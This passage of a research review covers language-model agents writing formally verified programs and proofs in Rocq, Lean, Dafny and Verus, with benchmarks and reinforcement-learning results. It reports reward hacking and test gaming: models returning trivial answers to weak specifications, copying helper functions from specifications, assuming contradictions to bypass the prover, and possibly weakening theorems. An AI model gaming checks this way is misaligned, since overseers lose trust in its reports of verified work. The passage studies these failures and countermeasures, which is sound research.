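The plan also separates pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs, from code that interacts with the outside world. Rocq checks the pure core, which decodes instructions and updates the processor's state, but no proof covers the C++ code that the agent wrote around it.

Fang and Xiong tested the combined program instead. It passed all 265 tests the model had written. They also fuzzed it for 12 hours, running it on 98.2 million automatically varied inputs, and none caused a crash or hang. But this fuzzing would not have detected a wrong number in a register. The model also wrote both the program and the tests, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual.

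When a proof fails, the agent receives the error and the goals still open. After a set number of failed repairs, it checks the theorem, the function and the data types against the original requirement, and may rewrite any of the three. Unlike a loop with a fixed specification, this lets the agent correct a theorem it stated wrongly, but the agent could also replace a difficult theorem with a weaker one, and Rocq would accept the proof.

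Fang and Xiong blame the agent's failure in Dafny on the lack of a visible proof state like Rocq's. But AxDafny's results show that an agent can benefit from repeated attempts in Dafny too, at least on shorter programs.

A single success shows that an agent can build a working program with a verified core without human help, but not how often it would succeed if it ran again or whether it could manage a different kind of project. An interpreter is a favourable case because it divides into many small functions that hardly depend on each other. The specifications and proofs averaged about 20 lines per instruction, whereas P³ needed 1,105 lines for one tree deletion. The interpreter is therefore better evidence that agents can handle many easy proofs than that they can handle hard ones.

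### Spending less on each proof

A large program may need hundreds of proofs, most of them routine, so using an expensive model at full effort on each would waste money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, a system that tries to spend only what each proof requires. It takes the program and specification as fixed and writes only the proofs.

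A language model acts as a router. It chooses which goals to work on, how much reasoning to allow, and which of four procedures to use:

- Automatic proof search, which needs no language model.
- A proof writer, which repairs its attempts using Lean's messages.
- A planner, which proposes lemmas that several goals can share.
- A reviewer, which looks for counterexamples and decides when to abandon an approach.

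The paper derives a rule for when an attempt is worth its cost. Suppose an attempt costs c, has a probability p of finishing all the remaining work, and changes nothing if it fails. If the best available route from this point has an expected cost of J, the attempt is worthwhile when c ≤ pJ. For example, if J is $2, a 10-cent attempt needs at least a 5% chance of success.

Shared lemmas complicate the choice. Suppose two goals each take 5 units of effort to prove directly, while a lemma that makes both trivial takes 6. Proving the lemma wastes effort if there is only one goal to prove, but saves 4 units across the pair. The router therefore takes the dependencies between goals as input. It can't calculate the effort exactly, so it estimates it from the results of earlier attempts.

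The strongest rival on single functions was Humanize, an open-source proving agent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, both systems solved 157 of the 161 Clever problems. Solving those cost $94.40 with CoCo-Prover and $136.60 with Humanize, or about 60 and 87 cents per problem. Across the three single-function benchmarks, CoCo-Prover's savings with that model ranged from 1.3% on AlgoVeri to 30.9% on Clever. The researchers counted only problems that both systems solved, since a system that stops early without a solution would otherwise look cheap.

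CoCo-Prover also proved all 189 Verina theorems with this model. Goedel-Code-Prover had found counterexamples to 23 of them, so the two groups probably used different versions of the benchmark.

The difference was much larger on Vero, a set of 43 tasks based on whole code repositories. With GPT-5.6 Terra, CoCo-Prover solved 23 and OpenAI's Codex coding agent solved one. The task Codex solved was the only case in which a rival was cheaper than CoCo-Prover, at $1.60 against $3.60. The researchers think an agent cannot keep track of so many related goals in a single conversation. This may explain why dividing the work helped here but hurt in Yao's thesis, where the tasks were small enough for one agent. CoCo-Prover also keeps every accepted lemma and a record of failures, so it repeats less work than Yao's first design.

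When the researchers removed the lemma planner and reran 30 problems with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cost rose by 41.6% and the system solved only 27. Replacing the router with a fixed order of procedures raised the cost by 39.9%, and the system solved 29. Removing automatic proof search raised the cost by only 5.8%.

### Where an agent needed a human guide

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a less tidy task, formalising a 2009 research paper on concurrent programs in Lean. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to do this. The agent wrote a plan and nearly all the code, while the researcher told it what to do next and checked the results. About halfway through the plan, they had 2,535 lines of Lean.

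The agent usually got a change roughly right and needed another round or two of guidance. It fairly often got stuck repeating the same fix, especially after a change to a basic definition that affected many other parts. It became noticeably better at proofs once it had a tool for inspecting Lean's proof state, which is consistent with Fang and Xiong's explanation.

The most damaging mistakes were rare. In these cases, the agent misunderstood a concept and wrote a definition that Lean accepted but that differed in meaning from the paper's. It described its misunderstanding in comments, later read them and built more code on them. An expert took so long to find and undo these errors that the researcher thought the whole project had probably been slower than working by hand.

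Models have improved much since then, and a current agent would probably make fewer such mistakes. But more repair rounds would not have exposed these mistakes, because Lean reports no error when a consistent definition describes the wrong concept.

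## Training models on the prover's verdicts

A repair loop doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model that needed 20 rounds to find an invariant for one task will start the next task no better at finding invariants. Training can make the improvement last by adjusting those parameters. It needs either many examples of verified programs or a way to score the model's own attempts, and a prover can help with both.

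### Making verified programs to train on

Verified code is much scarcer than Python code. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) reports that when the VeruSyn dataset came out, all open-source systems verified with Verus totaled well under 200,000 lines, plus fewer than 1,000 stand-alone tasks. Li and colleagues, who developed Goedel-Code-Prover, also point out that textbooks and online discussions are full of mathematical reasoning, but almost nobody explains in ordinary language how to prove that a program meets its specification.

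Developers can use a prover to get training data from a weak model. In this method, called expert iteration, the model attempts many tasks, the prover rejects the failures, and the developers train the model on what remains. The improved model then solves some tasks it couldn't solve before, and those solutions become training data for the next round. According to Yao, trained Lean provers in mathematics also started with expert iteration.

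*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) applied the method to Verus in a system called SAFE. Its developers collected 45,495 short Rust programs and translated 21,398 of them into the part of Rust that Verus supports. GPT-4o took a month to produce the first 3,673 verified programs. The developers trained an existing model further on these programs and had it attempt the rest. Before the last round of training, they had 9,706 verified programs and 10,486 debugging examples, which show how to repair a failed proof.

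*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, which fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on SAFE's data and had it write Rust programs from scratch, with specifications and proofs. VeruSyn kept the programs that Verus accepted and used them to train the next version of the model. Programs that a model invents freely tend to use only a few of Verus's features, so experts also wrote seed programs for each topic in the Verus tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variants of each. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the verifier's results also guide which specifications the model proposes next.

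### ATLAS

A program with a proof is still poor training data if its specification barely constrains what the program does. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dafny pipeline designed to prevent this. It starts from about 12,800 programming-contest problems that come with Python solutions and tests. For each problem, a language model first writes a Dafny method signature, a precondition, a postcondition and tests. The pipeline then freezes these, except that the model may add postconditions while writing the program and its proof. The finished program must pass both the verifier and the tests.

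The researchers noticed that postconditions tended to become weaker as a model repeatedly corrected errors in a specification, so they used Dafny to check each specification against the known answers. In the running example, one test gives the answer 7 for [3, 7, 2]. The soundness check tests whether Dafny can prove that 7 satisfies the postcondition. The completeness check repeats this with a wrong answer, such as 8. If the postcondition contains only its first clause, that the result is at least as large as every element, then 8 satisfies it and the specification is too weak. Adding the second clause, that the result is in the array, rules out 8.

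The completeness check can miss a weak specification, because Dafny may fail to prove that the specification allows a wrong answer even when it does. A stricter version requires a proof that the specification allows no other answer, but this proof is often too hard for the solver.

ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs and extracted 19,385 training examples from them. In some, the model must write a program from a specification. In others, it must restore the proof annotations removed from a finished program. More than a third are repairs, taken from failed attempts at programs that were eventually verified.

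The researchers used these examples to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, where the model adds missing annotations to 782 programs, its score with five tries rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. Dafny can verify 26.9% of these programs with no annotations, so the model contributed very little before fine-tuning. On DafnySynthesis, where the model writes the specification, program and proof for simple tasks, its score rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. Without the soundness and completeness checks, it rose to 58.4%. But this benchmark mainly tests whether the output verifies and has a non-trivial specification, so it doesn't measure how much the checks improved the specifications.

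The trained model gained little from extra tries on DafnyBench, rising from 55.8% with one to 56.9% with ten. Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger general model, had already reached 89.2% with ten.

### Reinforcement learning and the problem of equal scores

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the examples it is given, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, the prover scores them, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn from proofs unlike any of the examples.

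A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each task it draws a group of attempts and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The training raises the probability of attempts with a positive A and lowers that of the others. If the reward is 1 for verifying and 0 for failing, and one attempt in eight verifies, A is about +2.65 for the successful attempt and about −0.38 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

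Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, works out how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

A group of eight attempts has over a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures when each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, but only about an 8% chance when each has a 1% chance. Verified programming is difficult for small models, so most of their groups may contain only failures and be useless for training. Sampling more attempts per group helps, but each one takes computing time and a call to the verifier.

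### Rewards for solving the wrong problem

Tan's first experiment seemed to show that the prover's verdict was enough to train a model. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications, giving a reward of 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for anything else. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

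When Tan inspected some of the outputs, he found that many of the programs were trivial. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another was to find the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, and the training rewarded a habit that would be useless on a properly specified task.

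Tan already checked for changed specifications and for commands that switch verification off, but these programs contained neither. He therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger benchmark for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. He kept only 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. When he repeated the training on these, the average reward reached 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. The reward was now more reliable, but successes were too rare for the model to learn much.

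He next trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it up to four attempts per task, showing it Dafny's messages after each failed attempt. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives the gain as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is from the smaller model.) But the model hardly learned to repair its failed programs. In a sample of 320 validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often submitted an empty program.

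Gloeckle and colleagues found a different shortcut in WybeCoder. The tasks require programs with loops and assignments, but its language, Velvet, also accepts any ordinary Lean function. GPT-5 often wrote a one-line program that returned the result of such a function, sometimes one copied from the specification. After the researchers added a language-model judge to reject these programs, the success rate on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. WybeCoder does not train a model, but its developers see it as a way to produce large sets of verified programs for training, and without the judge those sets would contain many of these one-line programs.

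Wrong specifications are also common in hand-written benchmarks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) judged 80 of the Clever benchmark's 161 specifications to be arguably wrong, and Clever's creators accepted every finding. A model trained on those tasks would often earn a reward for a wrong program, or no reward for a correct one.

### Credit for partial proofs

A verifier's error report contains more information than its verdict, because it lists the conditions that the verifier could not prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use this list to distinguish between failed attempts. They sort the conditions into five categories, such as postconditions, loop invariants and termination. If a task has N_c conditions in category c and the verifier reports e_c failures, the attempt's score for that category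 is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

A weighted average of these scores gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose only the two clauses of the postcondition count for the largest-element task. If a candidate starts from 0 and has suitable invariants, the prover can prove the first clause but not the second, so the candidate scores 0.5. A file that does not compile scores 0. The researchers count the conditions before the model begins, so the model can't raise its score by adding an easy invariant such as "true".

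Full verification adds 2 points. An attempt that changes the specification loses 1 point and cannot receive this bonus. An attempt that assumes what it was supposed to prove loses 3 points, while submitting nothing loses 1.5.

The model works as an agent with up to 20 turns. A second model, trained only to write proof annotations and then frozen, rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two versions determines the reward. Adding the second model raised the final score on DafnyBench from 88.7% to 93.5%.

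The table shows the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks solved. The first four rows use the same Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Writing program and proof | Adding annotations only |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 53.2 | 60.9 |
| Reward for full verification only | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Reward with partial credit | 93.5 | 76.7 |
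| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 97.6 | 95.4 |

Partial credit made a large difference when the model had to write both the program and the annotations, but almost none when it only had to add annotations. Fine-tuning made this Qwen model worse, although it had helped the model in ATLAS. The Qwen model was already much stronger, and it was fine-tuned only on finished solutions, whereas many of ATLAS's examples were repairs. Ma and colleagues think finished proofs do not teach a model what to try when its current proof is failing.

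The trained models' scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same held-out tasks they scored it on. Weak specifications may also have raised the scores, since the system checks that the specification is unchanged but not that it is strong enough. Tan's filter had kept only 294 of 443 DafnyBench tasks. But the model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on tasks in Verus, which it had never seen in training. This suggests that it learned more than the quirks of one benchmark.

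In another experiment, the agent had to fix issues in real Python projects and also verify a separate program that captured the required behaviour. Training raised the share of issues fixed from 59.6% to 72.5% with the specialist, but produced no clear upward trend without it.

### Learning to split a theorem

Goedel-Code-Prover scores each split of a theorem into simpler lemmas, and this decomposition score also serves as a graded reward in training. The model can therefore earn a reward for a good split before it has proved any of the lemmas.

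Li and colleagues began with about 5,000 training problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced 281,000 examples of splitting theorems and 151,000 of proving lemmas, and they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both. They then used GRPO with the decomposition score to improve the splitting. For the lemma proofs, which only pass or fail, they kept training on successful examples. The smaller model tried each lemma first, and they used a larger model only if it failed. They also added lemmas from successful splits to the training problems.

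The resulting system proved 62.0% of 427 theorems from three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning accounted for little of this. With 32 runs per theorem on Verina, the model proved 66.1% after fine-tuning alone and 68.8% after reinforcement learning was added. The researchers had the resources for only one training run, so even this small gain is uncertain. Most of the improvement came from the search procedure and examples written by larger models. The same search procedure raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.1% to 44.9% without extra training.

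### Specialised provers and general models with tools

Until recently, models trained to write formal proofs did better on program proofs than general models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, four specialised provers proved between 15.9% and 24.3% of the Verina theorems with 128 tries, and general models proved between 10.6% and 19.6%. Goedel-Code-Prover did far better than either group, but it used a much longer search.

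General models now lead when they have tools for working with Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. An agent can hand a lemma to another agent, which works in a separate conversation and returns only its result. The agents can also test many proof steps at once. The table compares published percentages.

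| System | Verina | AlgoVeri | NTP4VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models without tools | 10.6–19.6 | 5.2–18.2 | 0–1.7 |
| Specialised provers | 15.9–24.3 | 19.5–23.4 | 2.2–3.0 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8 | 62.3 | not tested |
| EasyProver | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

NTP4VC consists of 600 verification conditions from existing software projects. EasyProver's figures include theorems it refuted, while the other rows count only proofs. This difference does not explain EasyProver's lead. Counting refutations raises Goedel-Code-Prover's scores only to about 81% on both Verina and AlgoVeri. On NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 theorems and refuted nine.

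Combining the two kinds of model does not necessarily help either. In WybeCoder, GPT-5 alone solved 57.7% of the Verina tasks. GPT-5 paired with Goedel-Prover, a model trained on mathematical proofs, solved 40.7%, despite using four times as many agents.

These results do not show that training on a prover's verdicts is unnecessary. Developers of general models rarely publish their training data, which may include many such verdicts. Ganguly and colleagues also did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so it is unclear how much the rest of EasyProver adds. Specialised training can still be worthwhile for someone who wants a smaller model. The 35-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained came close to Claude Opus 4.7 at writing verified programs, although it was well behind at adding annotations.

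A model that solves every task gets the same reward each time, so training a stronger model will require harder tasks. Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS to generate such tasks. It has a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translates them into Lean and generates statements about them. The translations keep the fixed-width integers and possible failures of the originals, which makes the proofs harder. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. Proofs and refutations could be used to reward the prover and to check whether the model that wrote a statement got it right, but the researchers have not yet trained a model this way.

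## How often models produce verified code

Published success rates for verified code range from almost zero to 100%. Models have improved quickly, but the rates also depend on how much the model has to write and how many attempts it gets. Li and colleagues, who developed P³, sort benchmarks by what the model has to produce. DafnyBench supplies the program and specification, so the model writes only the proof. The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri supply a specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. Verina and Clever can require the model to write all three.

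### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. After discarding faulty ones, they tested nine models on 2,334 Dafny tasks, 2,166 Verus tasks and 2,361 Lean tasks. They scored another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on the large-number ("bignum") tasks, and received the error messages from its failed attempts.

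Together, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model in Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1 with 67.5%, and GPT-5 was best in both Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%).

The tasks differ between languages, so these three percentages don't show how much harder one language is than another. The table gives the percentage of tasks that at least one model solved, for four of the benchmark's eight sources.

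| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
| APPS programming exercises | 83.0 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| NumPy functions, as Hoare triples | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| Bignum arithmetic | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| All eight sources | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |

The Lean versions of the HumanEval tasks come from Clever, which has its own hand-written specifications, whereas a language model wrote the Dafny versions from Python programs. The NumPy tasks in Lean rely on a feature so new that the models had probably seen few examples. These tasks make up a quarter of the Lean set, and leaving them out would raise the Lean score from 27% to 33%. Verus and Lean were level on APPS, and Lean was ahead on the bignum tasks.

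Dafny had the highest success rate on every source, so it was probably the easiest language for these models. The size of its lead means little, though, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a "success" may require only a check on array bounds in one language and a full proof of correctness in another.

Some of the valid proofs were also for a different task than the one intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

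Adding an English description to the prompt did not significantly improve results on the Verina tasks in Dafny and Verus. At least one model solved 87.3% of the Dafny tasks without the description and 86.6% with it. In Verus, the share fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. The lack of improvement is plausible, since a good specification already determines what the program must do, and the models' main difficulty was the proof. But the test covered fewer than 160 short tasks per language, and a description might matter more where the specification is incomplete.

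Scores on part of the benchmark have since risen sharply. When Yao reran 423 of the Lean tasks in 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 calls per task. The nine models of 2025 had together solved 31% of the same tasks. The rerun covered less than a fifth of the Lean tasks, so it does not give a new score for Lean as a whole.

### AlgoVeri and the same tasks in three languages

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to compare Dafny, Verus and Lean fairly, using matching specifications in all three languages. Its 77 textbook tasks include heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Experts wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied, and showed that dropping any clause would let unwanted programs pass. For instance, without the clause that a sorted list must contain the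 original elements, a program could return any sorted list. Because the specifications have to match across languages, some are unnatural in Lean and may make its proofs harder.

After the prover accepts a program, a language model judges whether the program implements the requested algorithm. The table gives the percentage of tasks with an accepted program before and after this judgement.

| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
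|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 repair rounds | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 rounds | 41.6 → 30.5 | 7.8 → 6.5 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0 → 13.5 | 7.7 → 7.0 | 12.6 → 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |

Every model did best in Dafny, which confirms that Dafny's lead in the vericoding benchmark was not only due to easier tasks. The order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash solved 19 tasks in Verus and 6 in Lean, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved 9 in each. Each of the 77 tasks is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

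The judge rejected 12 of the 43 Dafny programs by Gemini that had passed verification, and 9 of the 18 Lean programs by GPT-5.3 Codex. Some programs had bypassed the prover, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others had valid proofs but implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, when asked for union-find, a data structure for merging sets, some models left out path compression, the step that makes it fast. Their programs still met the specification, which had no speed requirement.

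Gemini's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled between its first attempt and its last repair round. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after three or four rounds, and repair helped it no more than parallel sampling did. Ten separate runs raised its Dafny score from 13.5% to 28.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model responded to error messages by writing a new attempt rather than correcting the old one.

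The models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but very poorly on advanced data structures and graph algorithms, which require proofs about a whole structure at once. A red-black tree, for example, stays balanced because every path from the root to a leaf contains the same number of black nodes. A proof that a rotation keeps the elements in order involves only a few neighbouring nodes, but a proof that an insertion is correct must show that all paths still have equal numbers of black nodes after a series of rotations and colour changes. Graph algorithms often need ghost variables as well. On the hardest graph tasks, success rates were close to zero in all three languages.

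By November 2026 a system had solved all 77 tasks in Lean. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This open-weight model, which had no special training for proofs, wrote both the programs and the proofs. The first run solved 66 tasks, and further runs that started from the saved work solved the other 11. Agents had no time limit and could take up to 10,000 turns, but the median task took 49 minutes. Including failed runs, tasks cost about nine cents each on average at DeepSeek's list prices.

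No judge checked the algorithms behind Eureka's score, so the comparable figure for GPT-5.3 Codex is 18 tasks, not 9. A separate checker confirmed that the specifications were unchanged and that the proofs contained no placeholders or extra axioms. Some of the 77 programs may still use a simpler or slower algorithm than the one in the task description. The result also does not show how well Eureka would perform in Dafny or Verus.

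### Writing the proof for a finished program

DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, has the longest record of scores. Claude 3 Opus verified 68% of them in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89.2% a year later in tests by Bursuc and colleagues. The nine models in those tests together verified 96.8%. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues verified 92.7%, or 725 programs, by running Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny's repair loop. That is 3.5 points above Claude Opus 4.1's result, though they report a lead of 6.5 points over the best earlier system.

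VeriContest, a newer benchmark, shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. It contains 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust, with specifications for Verus. In the original evaluation, models received the specification and the finished code and had one attempt at each proof. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced an accepted proof for 13.95% of the problems. A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in total.

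The newer model was evidently better even without repair. It solved 18 of 50 problems (36%), and these should be harder than average. But the reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

This is less of a concern in the same researchers' main experiment, because nobody had published proofs of these problems in Lean. They translated all 1,007 problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but this is not a first-attempt rate, because the agents could test drafts freely beforehand.

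Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which makes the translation tool. The translation is the part of their work with the weaker evidence. Test suites confirmed 658 of the translated specifications. Agents reviewed the rest, though only a sample in some groups, and found no errors. The researchers also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original Rust program.

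They then tried nine models on ten of the theorems, at five levels of reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest level and all ten at the others. GPT-6 Luna, also a small model, proved none at the two lowest levels and eight at the two highest. Four of the other six models proved all ten at every level, and the remaining two each missed one theorem at the lowest, so more effort mostly raised costs for these six. Ten theorems are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that proofs of this kind no longer require the largest ones.

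The AEGIS tasks look similar, but EasyProver proved only about half of the sample. It had 30 minutes per statement, while Serbanuta and colleagues allowed three hours per theorem. Ganguly and colleagues also had a model write some deliberately false statements. No system can prove these, so the score doesn't measure how often EasyProver fails on true statements.

### Aria and the lemmas of Iris

Many proofs about real software depend on large libraries of earlier results, whereas contest problems are self-contained. Iris, a framework in Rocq, is one of the most demanding of these libraries. Researchers use it to prove that concurrent programs handle shared memory correctly for every order in which the threads might act, and an expert can take days to prove a single lemma.

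In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules. Their system, Aria, used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, to write new proofs. After each failure, the agent received the failed step, the error and the open goal, and could retry up to 30 times per lemma.

Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas without human intervention, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. The hardest lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas it attempted about Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier systems had proved only about one in eight.

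Iris has been public for over a decade, so the model may have learned some of the original proofs. Kan and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the internet and the project's version history, and they report that the new proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. They also had Aria prove 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished Lean version of Iris. It proved all of them, 90.3% on the first attempt. Proofs of the corresponding Rocq lemmas exist, so the model could have known the ideas but not the text of the Lean proofs.

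However, Aria had an advantage that someone verifying a new program would lack. Experts had already chosen the definitions, divided the theory into thousands of lemmas and put them in a workable order, and every lemma was known to be provable. The division matters, as a comparison with Lean shows. Aria's first-attempt rate was only 75.5% on 49 Rocq lemmas covering material that the Lean version splits into 72 smaller ones.

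The choice of model also mattered, mainly for long proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Kimi K2.6 both proved all of a set of 40 lemmas with short proofs, though Kimi took about seven times as long. When a proof needed more than about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of over 200 lines.

### VeriSoftBench and work inside a repository

Tan notes that a model working in an existing Lean project must also handle imported definitions and lemmas specific to that project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems that depend on such definitions and lemmas, taken from 23 Lean repositories on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. It leaves out theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove. As with Aria, the model writes only the proof.

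Each model had eight samples per theorem, with up to three repair rounds each. In one setting, the prompt included only the definitions and lemmas relevant to the original proof. In the other, it included as much of the repository as would fit. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the theorems with the selected material and 34.8% with the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2% and 23.2%, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained on mathematical proofs, proved 5.6% and 5.2%. Finding the right lemmas was therefore part of the difficulty, but each model failed to prove most of the theorems even with the relevant lemmas supplied.

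Later scores come from a subset of 100 theorems, which Xin and colleagues adapted for a prover called Aristotle. The subset is easier because the model also sees the lemmas that precede the theorem in the same file. Aristotle proved 69 of the 100, and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. In October 2026, Lwin tested newer models on this subset in ordinary coding agents, again aiming for eight samples (*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*). The second-to-last column excludes proofs that depend on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

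| Agent and model | Effort | Proved | Standard axioms only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | Extra high | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | Low | 99 | 87 | $101 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | Low | 96 | 89 | $157 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 97 | 86 | $68 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 67 | 61 | $45 |

The stricter count is lower partly because some lemmas already in the repositories rest on unproved statements, so any proof that uses those lemmas does too. The agent software made a large difference. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 theorems in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode. With Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a second agent to review each proof, every combination reached 100 except OpenCode, which reached 70.

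Lwin did not run the full set of 500. The best scores on that set are still Gemini 3 Pro's from early 2026, and current models would probably do much better. Larger tasks remain harder. CoCo-Prover solved just over half of the whole-repository tasks in *Vero* (2026), and it wrote only the proofs. Vero also has a mode in which the model must write both the code and the proofs.

### VeriBench and starting from Python

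In all these tests, someone other than the model had written the specification. In VeriBench, from Stanford, the agent receives only a Python program with its description and tests. It must write a Lean version of the program, more tests, theorems about what the program does, and their proofs. The main release has 884 tasks, but the number varies from 452 in one Stanford version to 896 in another. The main scores come from a core set with 176 Lean reference files.

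The score is the geometric mean of three numbers between 0 and 1, (C × P × T)^(1/3). C is the share of the agent's files that compile, P is the average share of its own theorems that it proved, and T is an estimate of how well those theorems cover the ones in the human-reviewed reference file. A low value for one number reduces this score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Codex, for example, scores 0.29, whereas the ordinary average of its three numbers would be 0.45.

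| Agent | C: compiles | P: proved | T: coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without tools | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Each agent had an hour per task. Codex and Claude Code always produced a file that compiled, but most of their theorems had a placeholder instead of a proof. Their scores would have been low even if they had proved every theorem, because the theorems covered so little of the reference.

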